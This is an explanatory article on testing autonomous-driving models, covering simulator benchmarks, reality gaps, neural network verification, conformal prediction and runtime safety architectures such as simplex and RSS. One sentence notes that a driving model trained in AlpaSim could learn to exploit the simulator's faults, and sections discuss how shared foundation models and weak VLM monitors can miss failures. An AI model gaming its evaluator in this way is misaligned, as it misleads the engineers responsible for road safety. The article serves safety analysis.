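The two models' average open-loop errors differ by 5 millimetres, which is effectively a tie. NVIDIA gives no margin of error, but assuming the error varies between samples with a standard deviation of 0.9 metres, chance alone would typically shift each average by about 24 millimetres.

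In closed loop, the larger model drove 9% further between events. NVIDIA's table doesn't define the "±", which could be a standard error or a 95% margin. If the two results are independent, the ± on their difference is √(0.13² + 0.10²), or 0.16 km. The 95% interval for the difference is then −0.19 to 0.45 km if the table gives standard errors, or −0.03 to 0.29 km if it gives 95% margins. The larger model may well drive better, but these figures don't establish it because both intervals include zero.

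A paired comparison could settle the question with the same simulations. Some scenes are hard for both models, and comparing the models scene by scene cancels out this shared difficulty. *LaWanle* (2026), a study of how driving models handle turns, calculates the average difference between two models on the same turns, repeats the calculation for 10,000 random redraws of the scenes, and counts a difference as real only if the resulting 95% interval excludes zero.

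The AlpaSim score also does not estimate risk on the road, because its scenes represent unusually difficult driving. The score equates to a close encounter or a departure from the road every 1.5 kilometres, a rate at which nobody would put a car into service.

### How a good open-loop score can hide bad driving

An open-loop test puts the model back on the human driver's path before every prediction, so it can't show whether the model recovers from its own mistakes. Suppose the human drives in the middle of the lane, and two models each drift 5 centimetres to the side per second when they start there. Both have the same open-loop error. When they drive on their own, the first also corrects half of any existing offset each second, so it settles 10 centimetres from the middle. The second has rarely seen off-centre images in training and also makes any existing offset 30% larger each second,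 so after ten seconds it is more than 2 metres off and has left its lane.

*Alpamayo-R1* compares two NVIDIA models of the same size, trained on the same data, one that outputs its trajectory as tokens and one that uses flow matching. Flow matching reduced the open-loop error by only 5%, from 0.68 to 0.64 metres, but more than doubled the at-fault AlpaSim score, from 0.59 ± 0.17 to 1.27 ± 0.34 km. These margins are also wide, but the difference between the two scores is 1.8 times their combined margin, compared with 0.8 times for the two newer models.

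Open-loop and closed-loop results can move in opposite directions. *Qwen-Drive-1.0* reports results for a driving model before and after further training with reinforcement learning. After the further training, the model's average open-loop error over five seconds rose slightly, from 1.23 to 1.27 metres, but the share of AlpaSim scenes in which it left the road fell from 24% to 12%. Anyone choosing between the two versions by open-loop error would have picked the one that left the road more often. The further-trained version also drove more cautiously, completing 48% of the route on average instead of 54%.

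### The same simulator, the opposite ranking

Closed-loop scores depend heavily on the set-up. According to NVIDIA, Alpamayo 1.5 scores 1.37 km in AlpaSim and Alpamayo 1 only 0.73 km. *Qwen-Drive-1.0* reports the opposite order on 916 AlpaSim scenes, with 0.23 km for Alpamayo 1.5 and 0.36 km for Alpamayo 1. Leaving out events that weren't the car's fault didn't change that order (0.45 km and 0.58 km). It isn't clear why the two tests disagree. They used slightly different sets of scenes and may also have differed in the route instructions or other settings. Until the cause is known, neither ranking is good evidence of how the models would compare on a real road.

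Another model in the same test, DriveWAM, had close encounters in 56% of scenes, but was at fault for one in only 5% of scenes. It also drove slowly, completing 35% of the route on average. These results would be consistent with replayed traffic repeatedly running into a slow car from behind. DriveWAM scored 0.10 km counting all events and 0.53 km counting only at-fault ones, so the rule for assigning blame changed the result about fivefold.

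The software that assigns blame and detects events can have faults. NVIDIA's *AlpaSim E2E Closed Loop Challenge* (2026), the public competition's web page, lists several that the organisers found during the competition. In some scenes, a car that exactly followed the human's recorded path could still commit a violation. In October, the organisers corrected an error that had wrongly failed cars for leaving the permitted corridor, and re-evaluated the existing results. Testers can catch many such faults by running the human's path through the scoring software, though a violation on that path may also reflect a real mistake by the driver.

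### Validity as a measurable claim

It makes little sense to call a simulator valid or realistic in general. A useful claim specifies a quantity *Q*, such as the collision rate, along with the driving models *m* and the conditions *c* that it covers. It then states that

|*Q*(simulation, *m*, *c*) − *Q*(road, *m*, *c*)| ≤ *δ*,

where *δ* is the largest error that the safety argument can tolerate.

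The difference on the left is one form of what researchers call the reality gap. *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* (2026), a survey, uses the term for any discrepancy between something simulated and its real counterpart. It treats random variation between repeated simulations separately. A repeatable test gives the same result on every run, but that result can still be wrong if the simulator is inaccurate.

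A simulator can be valid for measuring one thing but not another. If every model crashes twice as often in simulation as on the road, engineers can still use the simulator to decide which of two models is safer, but not to predict how often either will crash. A simulator can also rank models in the wrong order. *Bridging the Sim-to-Real Gap under Real-Time Constraints in Autonomous Racing* (2026) calls this a performance flip and recommends that researchers report it.

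### How large the measured gaps are

The simplest way to measure the gap is to show a driving model real images and then simulated images of the same moments. *DecoupleGS* (2026) did this in open loop with the end-to-end model UniAD and four simulators. The table gives UniAD's average distance from the recorded path and the shortest time to a collision if the vehicles kept their current speeds.

| Source of the images | Average error | Shortest time to collision |
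|---|---|---|
| Real cameras | 0.76 m | 3.5 s |
| DecoupleGS | 0.82 m | 3.3 s |
| HUGSIM | 0.94 m | 2.8 s |
| OASim | 1.02 m | 2.9 s |
| RealEngine | 1.15 m | 2.4 s |

The error was 51% larger with RealEngine's images than with real ones, yet *RealEngine* (2025) reports a gap of about 1% for its own simulator. Both results can be right, because that study used a different driving model, DiffusionDrive, and compared NAVSIM scores instead of distances. These scores depend largely on whether the trajectory passes certain checks, so a trajectory can shift by half a metre and keep its score if it still passes them. But each paper found that its own simulator came close to reality, which is a good reason to want tests by people who didn't build any of the simulators.

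Closed-loop comparisons are more relevant but harder to do, because someone has to drive a real car running the same software. *Industrial-Grade Sensor Simulation via Gaussian Splatting* (2025) took 50 real clips of car-following and cut-ins and reran the same onboard software on them in simulation. It measured how far the simulated car drifted from the real one, once with simulated sensor data and once with the perception results from the real drive. The drift was similar in both cases, so the simulated sensor data added little error in these two common situations.

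For simulation results to carry over to the road, the simulated car has to brake and steer like the real one, even if the simulated images are perfect. If the simulator assumes braking at 6 metres per second squared and the real road allows only 5, a car at 40 km/h needs about 2 metres more to stop than in the simulation. *A Multi-Modality Evaluation of the Reality Gap in Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) found gaps in both perception and vehicle control, and concluded that simulation alone is insufficient. The study used a small-scale vehicle, simple tracks and a simulator without photorealistic images, so the gaps may be larger than they would be for a robotaxi.

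An imperfect simulator can also be useful when combined with real driving. By simulating the same routes, engineers can detect whether the real test drives were unusually easy and correct for this. NVIDIA claims that adding AlpaSim runs reduces the variance of some real-world measurements by up to 83%. In the standard form of this method, called control variates, the variance falls by at most *ρ*², where *ρ* is the correlation between simulated and real results. A reduction of 83% would then require a correlation of at least 0.91. That would be a strong correlation, but 83% is the best case, and the correlation may be much weaker in situations that the test drives didn't include.

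### When there is no recording to compare with

All these measurements need a real drive to compare with the simulated one. Engineers have thousands of recordings of ordinary cut-ins, a few of flooded roads and probably none of an elephant in the street, so they have the least evidence of a simulator's validity in the situations where simulation would be most useful. Even if a simulator matches reality in 10,000 ordinary scenes, engineers still need a separate argument that it will match reality in a flood.

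A few recordings of a rare event are weak evidence that a simulator reproduces such events accurately. Suppose engineers have five recordings of cars meeting deep water, and the simulator reproduces the car's response correctly in all five. Even if the five are a fair sample, the 95% lower confidence bound on how often the simulator matches the real response is only 55% (0.05^(1/5)).

Engineers can make the problem easier by requiring a simulator to be accurate only in the ways a test depends on. To test whether a car stops before deep water, a simulator has to reproduce how the water appears to the cameras and lidar, but not what happens to the car once it is floating. Engineers can test some of this accuracy on ordinary recordings. For example, they could give the Waymo World Model only the camera images from a real drive through shallow puddles, have it generate the lidar data, and compare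 these with the real lidar readings.

Recreating past failures is a more demanding test of a simulator. Engineers could recreate the construction closure near Burlingame that three Waymo cars drove into, using only information from before the cars entered it. They could then run the software version from those cars many times and count how often it drives in. If it never does, the simulator is missing something that mattered on the real road. If it often does, the simulator has reproduced a rare failure, and engineers can trust it more when they test a correction.

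Agreement between two simulators is weaker evidence than agreement between a simulator and real driving. If several driving models ranked in the same order on generated images as on reconstructed ones, the faults of one rendering method would probably not explain the ranking. Both sets of images could still differ from reality in the same way.

### One foundation model behind the driver, the simulator and the critic

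Waymo's driver, simulator and Critic (the AI system that looks for bad driving) all derive from the same foundation model, so an error in that model could affect all three and go undetected.

Suppose each of the three mishandles 1% of all kinds of situation. If their errors were independent, all three would mishandle only one kind in a million. If half of each one's errors came from the shared foundation model, all three would mishandle the same 0.5% of kinds, or one in 200. A developer who assumed independence would underestimate the share that all three mishandle by a factor of about 5,000.

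Part of Waymo's answer is to have the foundation model represent objects and road elements explicitly, which Waymo says provides verifiable feedback for the Critic. In simulation, this is a strong safeguard against some errors. The simulator places each pedestrian at a known position, so a simple geometric check detects a collision even if the Critic's neural network would have missed the pedestrian. The check doesn't help if the simulator never generates such a pedestrian. It is also less reliable on recordings from the road, where the list of objects comes from the car's own perception, which may have missed the same pedestrian.

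Waymo also relies on feedback from its driverless fleet, and says there is "no substitute" for this experience. Real streets contain things that the foundation model would never generate. But if the Critic selects which events engineers look at, its errors also limit what they learn from real driving. Reports of crashes, police citations and complaints don't depend on the Critic. For example, the Austin school district counted illegal passes using cameras on its own buses.

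It is also unclear how much the three systems share. Waymo describes its simulator as adapted from the Waymo Foundation Model, but says it built the Waymo World Model on Genie 3, which learned from a very large and varied set of videos. If the simulated images come mostly from Genie 3, the simulator may not have all of the driver's weaknesses.

NVIDIA's tools raise a similar concern because OmniDreams and the reasoners in the Alpamayo models both come from the company's Cosmos family. NVIDIA also offers AlpaGym, which trains driving models inside AlpaSim, so a model could learn to score well in AlpaSim by exploiting the simulator's faults. Anyone who trains a model this way needs a different simulator for the final test.

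Waymo could largely settle the matter for its own systems with data it probably already has. It could run the Critic on incidents that were found without it and measure the share it flags. If the Critic flags 95% of the bad driving in Waymo's usual tests but only 60% of these incidents, the usual results are too optimistic. Waymo could also test the driver on the same scenes in another developer's simulator, have outside reviewers judge the results, and count the failures that its own simulator and Critic missed.

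The most convincing evidence that simulation results carry over to the road would be predictions made before a release. Waymo could record how often its simulations predict that a new version will enter closed lanes, pass stopped school buses or brake hard without cause, and later publish these figures next to the actual rates on the road.

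## Mathematical guarantees about the model itself

Even a perfectly realistic simulation shows only what a driving model does in the scenes engineers run. Neural network verification can prove that a network behaves as required for every input in a set, including inputs nobody has tried. Conformal prediction limits how often a model's outputs will be wrong, and engineers can use it without looking inside the model. Both methods guarantee something narrower than safety on the road.

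### Proving a property for every input

A verifier is a program that takes a network *f*, a set of inputs *X* and a set of acceptable outputs *Y*, and tries to prove that

for every *x* in *X*, *f*(*x*) lies in *Y*.

It may instead find a counterexample, an input in *X* with an unacceptable output, which engineers can then study. Or it may run out of time before determining whether a counterexample exists.

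We can do a small proof by hand. Suppose a toy network takes in *x*, the car's distance in metres to the right of the lane's centre (negative if it is to the left), and outputs a braking strength *y* in metres per second squared. It has three neurons:

*h*₁ = max(0, *x*), *h*₂ = max(0, −*x*), *y* = *h*₁ + *h*₂.

The max(0, ·) operation, called ReLU, is one of the most common in neural networks. Engineers want to prove that *y* stays below 1.5 whenever *x* is between −1 and 1.

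The simplest method, interval bound propagation, passes a range of values through the network layer by layer. If *x* is between −1 and 1, then *h*₁ and *h*₂ are each between 0 and 1, so the method calculates that their sum *y* is between 0 and 2. This range includes values above 1.5, so the method fails to prove the property. The property is still true, because *y* is the car's distance from the centre and never exceeds 1. For *y* to reach 2, the car would have to be a metre to the right and a metre to the left at the same time. The method doesn't rule this out because it bounds *h*₁ and *h*₂ separately, without accounting for the fact that both depend on the same *x*.

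Interval bounds always contain the network's true outputs, but they get looser with every layer. In *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism*, Vorobyov and Ilyushin (2026) used intervals for part of a calculation that normally relies on a tighter method. In small networks that read handwritten digits, this change moved the output bounds by up to 6 with four layers and by almost 800 with six.

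The tighter method keeps each bound as a formula in *x*. If the input *z* of a ReLU lies between *l* and *u*, with *l* below zero and *u* above it, then

max(0, *z*) ≤ *u*(*z* − *l*)/(*u* − *l*).

In the toy network, this gives *h*₁ ≤ (*x* + 1)/2 and *h*₂ ≤ (1 − *x*)/2. Adding these bounds cancels *x* and gives *y* ≤ 1, which proves the property.

When even these bounds are too loose, a verifier can split the problem into cases, a strategy called branch and bound. If *x* is between −1 and 0, *h*₁ is zero and *y* is at most 1. If *x* is between 0 and 1, *h*₂ is zero and *y* is again at most 1. Plain intervals are therefore enough in this example once the set is split in two.

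Exact solvers such as Reluplex always reach an answer given enough time, because they account for every possible combination of on and off neurons. If 50 neurons could be either on or off, there can be 2⁵⁰ combinations, or about a million billion. The problem is NP-complete, so every known exact method can take exponentially long in the worst case. The leading tool, α,β-CROWN, combines linear bounds with branch and bound, and works on thousands of cases in parallel.

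### How large a network verifiers can handle

Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, report how 13 tools performed on standard problems. These are some of the results most relevant to driving:

| Networks | Parameters | Properties | Best results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image classifier (VGG-16) | 138 million | 18 | All proved |
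| Object classifiers, with small camera movements | 0.5–7.4 million | 100 | 93 proved, 6 refuted |
| Traffic sign classifiers | 0.9–1.8 million | 45 | None proved, 36 refuted |
| Vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 200 | 123 proved by the overall winner, 200 by another tool |

The number of parameters is a poor guide to how hard a model is to verify. Some of the VGG-16 properties allow only one pixel to change, so most neurons stay firmly on or off. Transformers, the type of network behind most language models, multiply quantities that all depend on the input, and the products are harder to bound. The result of 200 out of 200 also needs some caution because the problem set had few cases with known counterexamples. Its designers removed most of them, and they warn that the set may therefore fail to catch tools that report false proofs.

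Alpamayo 2 Super, NVIDIA's largest driving model, has about 250 times as many parameters as VGG-16 and about 450,000 times as many as the largest of these vision transformers. It chooses its trajectory by random sampling, so a proof has to cover the random numbers as well as the images. It also runs its reasoner once for every token of the reasoning trace, so a verifier would have to follow many passes through billions of parameters.

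Better engineering may overcome this obstacle. Vorobyov and Ilyushin split a verifier's data between two graphics processors, which reduced the peak memory use of each by 34–39% in their tests without changing the bounds. Vibecheck, which came second in the competition, took two months to write with the AI coding tool Claude Code. In *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ladner and Althoff (2026) verified how closely simplified stand-ins match single layers of small language models. They had to describe the inputs to each layer separately, because verifiers "do not scale yet to the full model".

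In *Formal Safety Verification and Refinement for Generative Motion Planners*, Nath, Yin and Chou (2025) train a small network to follow the paths a large planner proposes, then verify the resulting motion, which avoids having to verify the large planner itself. They tested this with diffusion, flow-matching and vision-language planners on ground robots and quadcopters, not cars. On a street, a proof about the car's motion would still depend on another part of the system locating pedestrians correctly.

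Nath and colleagues put the limit of verification at a few hundred neurons, far fewer than the networks in VNN-COMP have. Their limit may be lower partly because they need closed-loop guarantees, where the bounds from one time step become the input set for the next and can loosen each time. Sasaki notes in *ARCH-COMP26 AINNCS* that VNN-COMP covers only open-loop properties, while a separate contest covers closed-loop ones.

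A proof also applies only to the exact network that the tool checked, so engineers need a new proof after updating or quantising the network. The tools can have bugs too. In the main part of the competition, α,β-CROWN solved 3,164 problems correctly and gave one incorrect answer, while NeuralSAT, which came fourth, gave 94 answers that were wrong or lacked a valid counterexample. Ladner and colleagues want future tools to produce proofs that other software can check.

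### Why robustness around one image is not safety on the road

Most research on verification concerns local robustness. Engineers start with an image *x*₀ that a network classifies correctly and try to prove that it gives the same answer for every image *x* that satisfies

|*x*ᵢ − *x*₀ᵢ| ≤ *ε* for every colour value *i*.

If *ε* is 1/255, each colour value can change by at most one level out of 256. In the traffic sign results, small changes to an image made the networks misread the sign in at least 36 of 45 cases, so such proofs address a real weakness.

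For a planner, the equivalent property is that small changes to the image cause only small changes to its trajectory. A planner satisfies this property even if it misses a half-hidden pedestrian in the original image and in every slightly changed version.

The sets are also tiny. In some of the competition's problems, the camera moved as little as a hundredth of a millimetre. A car at 40 km/h travels that far in about a millionth of a second, so the next camera frame lies far outside such a set.

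Increasing *ε* soon makes the property unreasonable. Suppose a pedestrian's coat has a brightness of 60 on a scale of 0 to 255, and the road behind it is at 80. If *ε* is 10 levels, the set includes an image in which both are at 70 and the coat is invisible. A slightly larger *ε* could hide the whole person. A planner that had to brake for every image in the set would then have to brake for what looks like an empty road. But dusk might darken the whole scene by 50 levels, so a set small enough to keep the pedestrian visible is too small to include dusk. *Testing Between the Test Cases* makes the same objection, that a set large enough to contain a night image also contains images no camera could record.

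Training a network to be provably robust can also make it less accurate. In one of the competition's problem sets, networks trained to withstand changes of 2 levels classified about 84% of test images correctly, and the verifier could prove robustness for 60–66%. Networks trained to withstand 8 levels classified only about 57% correctly, and the verifier could prove robustness for about 35%. These networks sort small pictures into ten categories, a much easier task than driving.

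### A child about to run out

To prove that a car slows down for a child about to run into the road, engineers would have to define *X* as the set of all images that show such a child. Nobody can write that set as a list of limits on pixel values, because the child could be anywhere in the image, in any clothes, behind any vehicle. The only warning might be a ball rolling across the street.

A program that could decide whether any image belongs in *X* would already perform the recognition that engineers want to verify. If that program is a neural network, engineers have to verify it too. Faster computers would help engineers verify larger networks, but would not define *X*.

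A network that generates images can describe more realistic sets. In another competition problem, such a network draws a camera view of a vehicle ahead from five numbers, one for the distance and four for the surroundings, and another network estimates the distance from the image. The best tools proved that the estimate stayed within its limits for 8 of 21 ranges of these numbers, and found counterexamples for 12. This makes *X* easy to write down, but the proof covers only images that the generator can draw.

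*Testing Between the Test Cases* uses a single number, the strength *s* of a disturbance such as fog:

*x*(*s*) = *x*(clear) + *s* [*x*(fog) − *x*(clear)], with *s* between 0 and 1.

The researchers applied this to small steering networks with 5,152 to 101,888 ReLU neurons, while a separate controller kept the simulated car at 20 mph. At many positions along the road, the verifier calculated how far fog of any strength could shift the steering from its value in clear conditions. To pass, a network's average shift along the route had to be smaller than the steering error that would take the car out of its lane in 1.85 seconds.

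On the simulated highway, all six results for fog, night and low sun agreed with closed-loop driving tests. On a city road, a network trained only in clear conditions left its lane in fog on every lap. Its calculated error at full fog was only 0.69 times the limit, so it would have passed a check at full strength. The largest error at any single strength was 1.01 times the limit, at 41% of full fog. The paper treats this as a failure hidden between the test conditions. But the car left its lane at full fog, where the calculated error was within the limit, and nobody drove it at 41%. The method correctly rejected an unsafe network, but the results don't clearly show why the network failed.

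The average can also stay below the limit despite a short, dangerous error. If the steering error is ten times the limit at one of the 133 positions on the city road and zero elsewhere, the average is only 0.08 times the limit. By the paper's equations, the car would still leave its lane in about 0.6 seconds.

The proofs also assume that thinner fog looks like a blend of a clear image and a foggy one. Real fog hides distant objects more than near ones, so a blend doesn't match how the view changes as fog thickens. The method couldn't describe rain, because the simulator draws it with random variation. The results are useful for lane keeping, but *X* includes no pedestrians who might step into the road.

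### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction avoids both obstacles because it treats the model as a black box and uses recorded cases instead of a definition in pixels. It limits how often errors occur but does not rule them out.

Suppose a model predicts where a pedestrian will be in two seconds, and engineers want to draw a circle around the predicted position that contains the real one at least 90% of the time. The permitted failure rate *α* is 0.1. They calibrate the model as follows:

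1. Collect *n* cases that the model did not see in training, and measure the distance *R* between the predicted and actual positions in each.
2. Sort these distances from smallest to largest.
3. Find the *k*-th smallest distance, where *k* is (*n* + 1)(1 − *α*), rounded up. This is the threshold *q*.
4. In each new case, draw a circle of radius *q* around the predicted position.

With 99 cases, *k* is 90. If the 90th smallest error is 0.8 metres, the circle has a radius of 0.8 metres. The coverage theorem states that

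P(*R*ₙ₊₁ ≤ *q*) ≥ 1 − *α*,

where *R*ₙ₊₁ is the error in the new case. It requires the *n* calibration cases and the new case to be exchangeable, meaning that they would be equally likely to occur in any order. Cases drawn independently from the same conditions are exchangeable.

The proof assumes that the cases are exchangeable, so the new error is equally likely to take any of the *n* + 1 places in the ranking. The chance that it is among the *k* smallest is therefore *k*/(*n* + 1), which is at least 1 − *α*. This bound holds even if the model is inaccurate, though a poor model gets a larger circle.

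Researchers also build such regions along a whole predicted path. *CPNav* (2026) calls these "prediction tubes", which let a planner allow for errors in the forecast.

### Why one in ten million needs ten million cases

The threshold exists only if *k* is no larger than *n*. Otherwise the formula asks for a larger error than any in the calibration data, and the circle has to be infinitely large. The condition (*n* + 1)(1 − *α*) ≤ *n* can be rearranged as

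*n* ≥ 1/*α* − 1.

A failure rate of one in ten therefore requires at least 9 cases, one in a thousand requires 999, and one in ten million requires 9,999,999. The last rate isn't too strict for a car, because a planner that produces ten trajectories a second produces ten million in about 280 hours.

With the minimum number of cases, the threshold is the largest error in the data, so a single labelling mistake among ten million cases could make the circle too large to be useful.

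The theorem's guarantee is also an average over all the calibration sets engineers might have collected, and a particular set may contain unusually easy cases. With the minimum of about ten million cases, there is a 37% chance that the true failure rate is above one in ten million. To be 95% sure that the rate is no higher than that, engineers need about 30 million cases without an error above the threshold, the same number that the rule of three gives for road miles.

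### What the guarantee averages over

Coverage of 90% is an average over all kinds of scene. Suppose 90% of cases occur by day and 10% at night. If the circle contains the pedestrian in 95% of daytime cases but only 45% of night-time cases, the average is exactly 90% and the guarantee holds.

Engineers can calibrate day and night separately, but each group then needs its own minimum number of cases. With finite data, they can't keep dividing the data until every scene has its own guarantee unless they make further assumptions, as Marques, Fang and colleagues (2026) note in *Localized Conformal Safety Monitoring with Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Driving*.

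The same problem arises with rare dangerous cases. Suppose a conformal monitor classifies trajectories as safe or unsafe, and one in a thousand is unsafe. A monitor that calls every trajectory safe is right 99.9% of the time. To limit the share of unsafe trajectories that the monitor misses, engineers have to calibrate it on unsafe trajectories alone. For a limit of one in ten million, they would need about ten million unsafe trajectories, which means collecting about ten billion in total.

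### When conditions shift

Exchangeability fails if the new cases come from different conditions than the calibration cases, for instance when the company enters a new city or updates the planner. Even a small change can multiply a very low failure rate. Suppose engineers have established a rate of one in ten million, and then one new case in 100,000 is of a kind absent from the calibration data. If the model fails in all of those cases, its failure rate is about one in 100,000, a hundred times the promised rate.

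Repeated measurements of one event, such as 50 video frames of the same pedestrian, also violate the assumption.

Exchangeability is easy to ensure when a computer draws all the cases itself. NNV, one of the competition's tools, can use conformal prediction for networks too large for its exact methods. In the simplest version, the computer draws random inputs from *X*, calibrates on some of them and produces a guarantee for further random draws. Engineers still have to define *X*, however, and the situations a car meets on the street are not random draws from a set of pixel values.

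### A conformal monitor for driving plans

Marques and colleagues applied conformal prediction to trajectories from SimLingo, a driving model that uses images and language. In CARLA, an open-source simulator, they counted a trajectory as unsafe if following it for 2.5 seconds without replanning led to a collision. They drew each trajectory on the camera image and asked one of two vision-language models, each with about 8 billion parameters, whether it was safe.

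Without calibration, one VLM flagged 4.6% of the unsafe trajectories and the other flagged 39.1%. The researchers then trained a simple classifier on each VLM's internal results and calibrated it for a miss rate of 10%. They set separate thresholds for safe and unsafe cases, and gave more weight to calibration scenes that resembled the current one. The calibrated classifiers flagged 89.6% and 88.4% of the unsafe trajectories. With a single threshold for both safe and unsafe cases, these figures fell to 70.9% and 66.7%.

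This improvement came with many false alarms. The first monitor also flagged 51.8% of the safe trajectories, and the second 44.5%, so a car that braked at every alarm could hardly drive. About a quarter of the first monitor's alarms were correct, but 16% of the test trajectories were unsafe, far more than in normal driving. If one trajectory in 10,000 were unsafe and the monitor's error rates stayed the same, only about one alarm in 5,800 would be correct.

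The theorem does not strictly guarantee the 90% target in this experiment because, as Marques and colleagues acknowledge, frames from the same drive are correlated and the test scenarios differ from those used for calibration. The 89.6% is therefore a measured result, not a guaranteed rate. The 40,455 frames in the full dataset also come from only 30 scenarios of three types: sudden braking, pedestrians on the road and walls. The result is good evidence that calibration can make a VLM much better at spotting dangerous plans in similar scenes, but it sets no upper limit on how many dangerous plans the monitor would miss in a real city.

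## Safety checks and fallbacks outside the model

Engineers can't yet prove much about a large driving model itself, but they can limit what it can make the car do. They treat the model's trajectory as a suggestion, put a much simpler program between the model and the car's controls, and prove properties of that program. If the proof's assumptions hold, the car avoids certain crashes however badly the model plans.

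*Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns* (Sha, 2008) illustrates the idea with sorting. Suppose engineers have a fast sorting program that is too complex to verify and a slow one that they have proved correct. They run the fast program first. A small, verified program ensures that the fast program can only rearrange the items, then checks that the result is in order, which takes a single pass through the list. If the result is wrong or late, the slow program sorts the list instead, so the final list is always correct.

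A trajectory is harder to check than a sorted list because there is no simple test for good driving. For machines that move, Sha proposes checking only whether a simple controller could still recover after the next command. The Boeing 777 has a sophisticated flight controller and a second one that uses the older, well-understood control laws of the 747. The first should keep the aircraft in states that the second could handle.

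### The simplex architecture

This design is known as the simplex architecture. In a self-driving car, its parts would be:

- an untrusted planner, such as a vision-language-action model (VLA)
- a trusted fallback, such as a program that brakes in the car's lane until the car stops
- a checker, which monitors the car, its surroundings and the planner's output
- a switching rule, which determines when the fallback takes over.

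Let *S* be the set of all situations from which the fallback can prevent a crash. Before the car carries out the next short step of a plan, the checker calculates the situation *x*′ that the step would lead to. The switching rule is

if *x*′ is in *S*, follow the planner; otherwise, use the fallback.

A car that starts in *S* then stays safe. Every step the checker accepts ends in *S*, so the fallback is still available for the next step. If the checker rejects a step, the car is still in *S*, where the fallback works. The argument does not depend on how the planner works, so it applies to a network with 34 billion parameters as well as to a ten-line program.

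The fallback only has to bring the car to a safe stop, even if it could never finish the trip. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* describes this asymmetry between the fallback and the driving model as fundamental to the design.

*Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) describes two ways to justify trusting the fallback. Engineers can verify it in advance, which is easiest if it is very simple. Auto GCAS, for example, which keeps fighter jets from hitting the ground, uses a fixed roll and pull-up. Alternatively, software can check the fallback's plan each time before relying on it. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) proves that such checks can replace verification in advance. In one of its case studies, neural networks controlled groups of F-16 aircraft and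 sometimes issued unsafe commands, but the architecture provably prevented collisions.

Phan, Grosu and colleagues (2019) write in *Neural Simplex Architecture* that in the traditional Simplex design, the fallback stays in control permanently once it takes over. A robotaxi built this way would end its trip at every alarm, so it also needs a rule for returning control to the planner. Sha adds that engineers have to verify the separation between the parts. A faulty planner must not be able to corrupt the checker's memory or use so much computing time that the fallback starts late.

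Calculating *S* is the difficult part. *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025) notes that engineers must design the switching rule for each use. The best-known candidate for driving comes from the car supplier Mobileye.

### Responsibility-Sensitive Safety

Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017), in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, introduced a set of rules called Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, or RSS. The simplest one covers a car that follows another in the same lane. The gap between them must be at least

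*d* = *vr*·*ρ* + ½*aρ*² + (*vr* + *ρa*)²/(2·*bmin*) − *vf*²/(2·*bmax*),

or zero if that is negative. The symbols mean the following:

- *vr* and *vf* are the speeds of the rear and front cars.
- *ρ* is the rear car's response time.
- *a* is the most the rear car might accelerate during that time.
- *bmin* is the least the rear car will brake after responding.
- *bmax* is the hardest the front car might brake.

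The first three terms add up to the rear car's stopping distance in the worst case, where it is still speeding up when the front car brakes. The last term is the front car's stopping distance. Because the front car brakes harder, the gap is smallest either at the start or once both cars have stopped, so the cars never touch if the gap is positive at both times.

Suppose both cars travel at 20 metres per second (72 km/h), with *a* = 2, *bmin* = 4 and *bmax* = 8 metres per second squared. With a response time of 0.5 seconds, the required gap is 10 + 0.25 + 55.1 − 25, or about 40 metres. It changes considerably with the assumptions:

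| Assumptions | Required gap |
|---|---|
| As above | 40.4 m |
| Response time of 1 second | 56.5 m |
| Front car can brake at 10 m/s² | 45.4 m |
| Front car could stop instantly | 65.4 m |
| Rear car can brake at only 2 m/s², as on snow | 95.5 m |

*Responsibility-Sensitive Safety* (Hasuo, 2022) shows how RSS fits the simplex architecture. The checker monitors the gap, and when the gap is about to become too small, the fallback brakes at *bmin* or harder, which RSS calls the proper response. Once the gap is large enough again, the planner can resume. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) proved that no collisions occur in this kind of lengthwise motion, using KeYmaera X, a program for proofs about moving machines, so this part doesn't rest on a pen-and-paper argument alone.

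Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues prove that no collisions happen if everyone follows the RSS rules, and that a car that follows them won't cause one. That car can still be in a crash, though. They point out that a car with others on every side can't protect itself if they all close in.

### Reachability analysis

RSS needs a separate rule for each type of situation, and Hasuo notes that there are a huge number of situation types. Where no rule applies, RSS can't check the planner. Reachability analysis is more general because it calculates where the car and other road users could be at each future moment. *An Empirical Analysis of the Use of Real-Time Reachability* (2022) describes a version in which the fallback takes over if the region the car could reach overlaps an obstacle or the region another vehicle could reach.

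Lin, Illing and Althoff (2025), in *SanDRA*, use reachability to check decisions by a language model. The model ranks several actions, such as "decelerate" and "follow lane". For each one, the software calculates

*R*ₖ is the set of all states the car can reach at time step *k* by carrying out the action without entering any space that another road user might occupy.

If *R*ₖ is empty at any step, the car has no safe way to continue the action, so the software rejects it. In one example, a car approached a junction at 7.7 metres per second with the instruction "drive faster". GPT-4o's first choice was to accelerate into the right lane, but *R*ₖ was empty after 2.4 seconds because a vehicle ahead blocked all the remaining space. Its second choice also failed, but its third, to slow down in the same lane, passed.

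The software calculates a region slightly larger than the true *R*ₖ because the exact one is too hard to compute. An empty region therefore proves that an action is unsafe, but a non-empty one doesn't prove that a safe trajectory exists, so a planner still has to find one. The software also keeps a fail-safe trajectory ready that ends in a state where the car can remain safe indefinitely.

The regions that other road users could occupy grow quickly with time. If another car can accelerate or brake at up to 12 metres per second squared, the limit Lin and colleagues used, it could be about 9 metres from its expected position after 1.2 seconds and 54 metres after 3 seconds. Pedestrians are even harder to allow for. Someone standing 2 metres from the car's path could run into it within 0.7 seconds at 3 metres per second. A checker that allowed for everything physically possible would hardly let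 a car drive down a shopping street, so any usable checker has to assume that people mostly behave reasonably.

In 800 recorded urban scenes, at least one of GPT-4o's top three actions passed the check 99.8% of the time on average. This test used the other vehicles' recorded paths, which a car on the road could not know in advance. It also left out the formal traffic rules, because many human drivers in such recordings had broken them.

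### What the guarantee assumes

All these proofs depend on the same few premises:

- The checker knows about every relevant object and its position.
- Other road users stay within the assumed limits.
- The brakes and tyres perform as assumed.
- The fallback leaves people in a safe situation.

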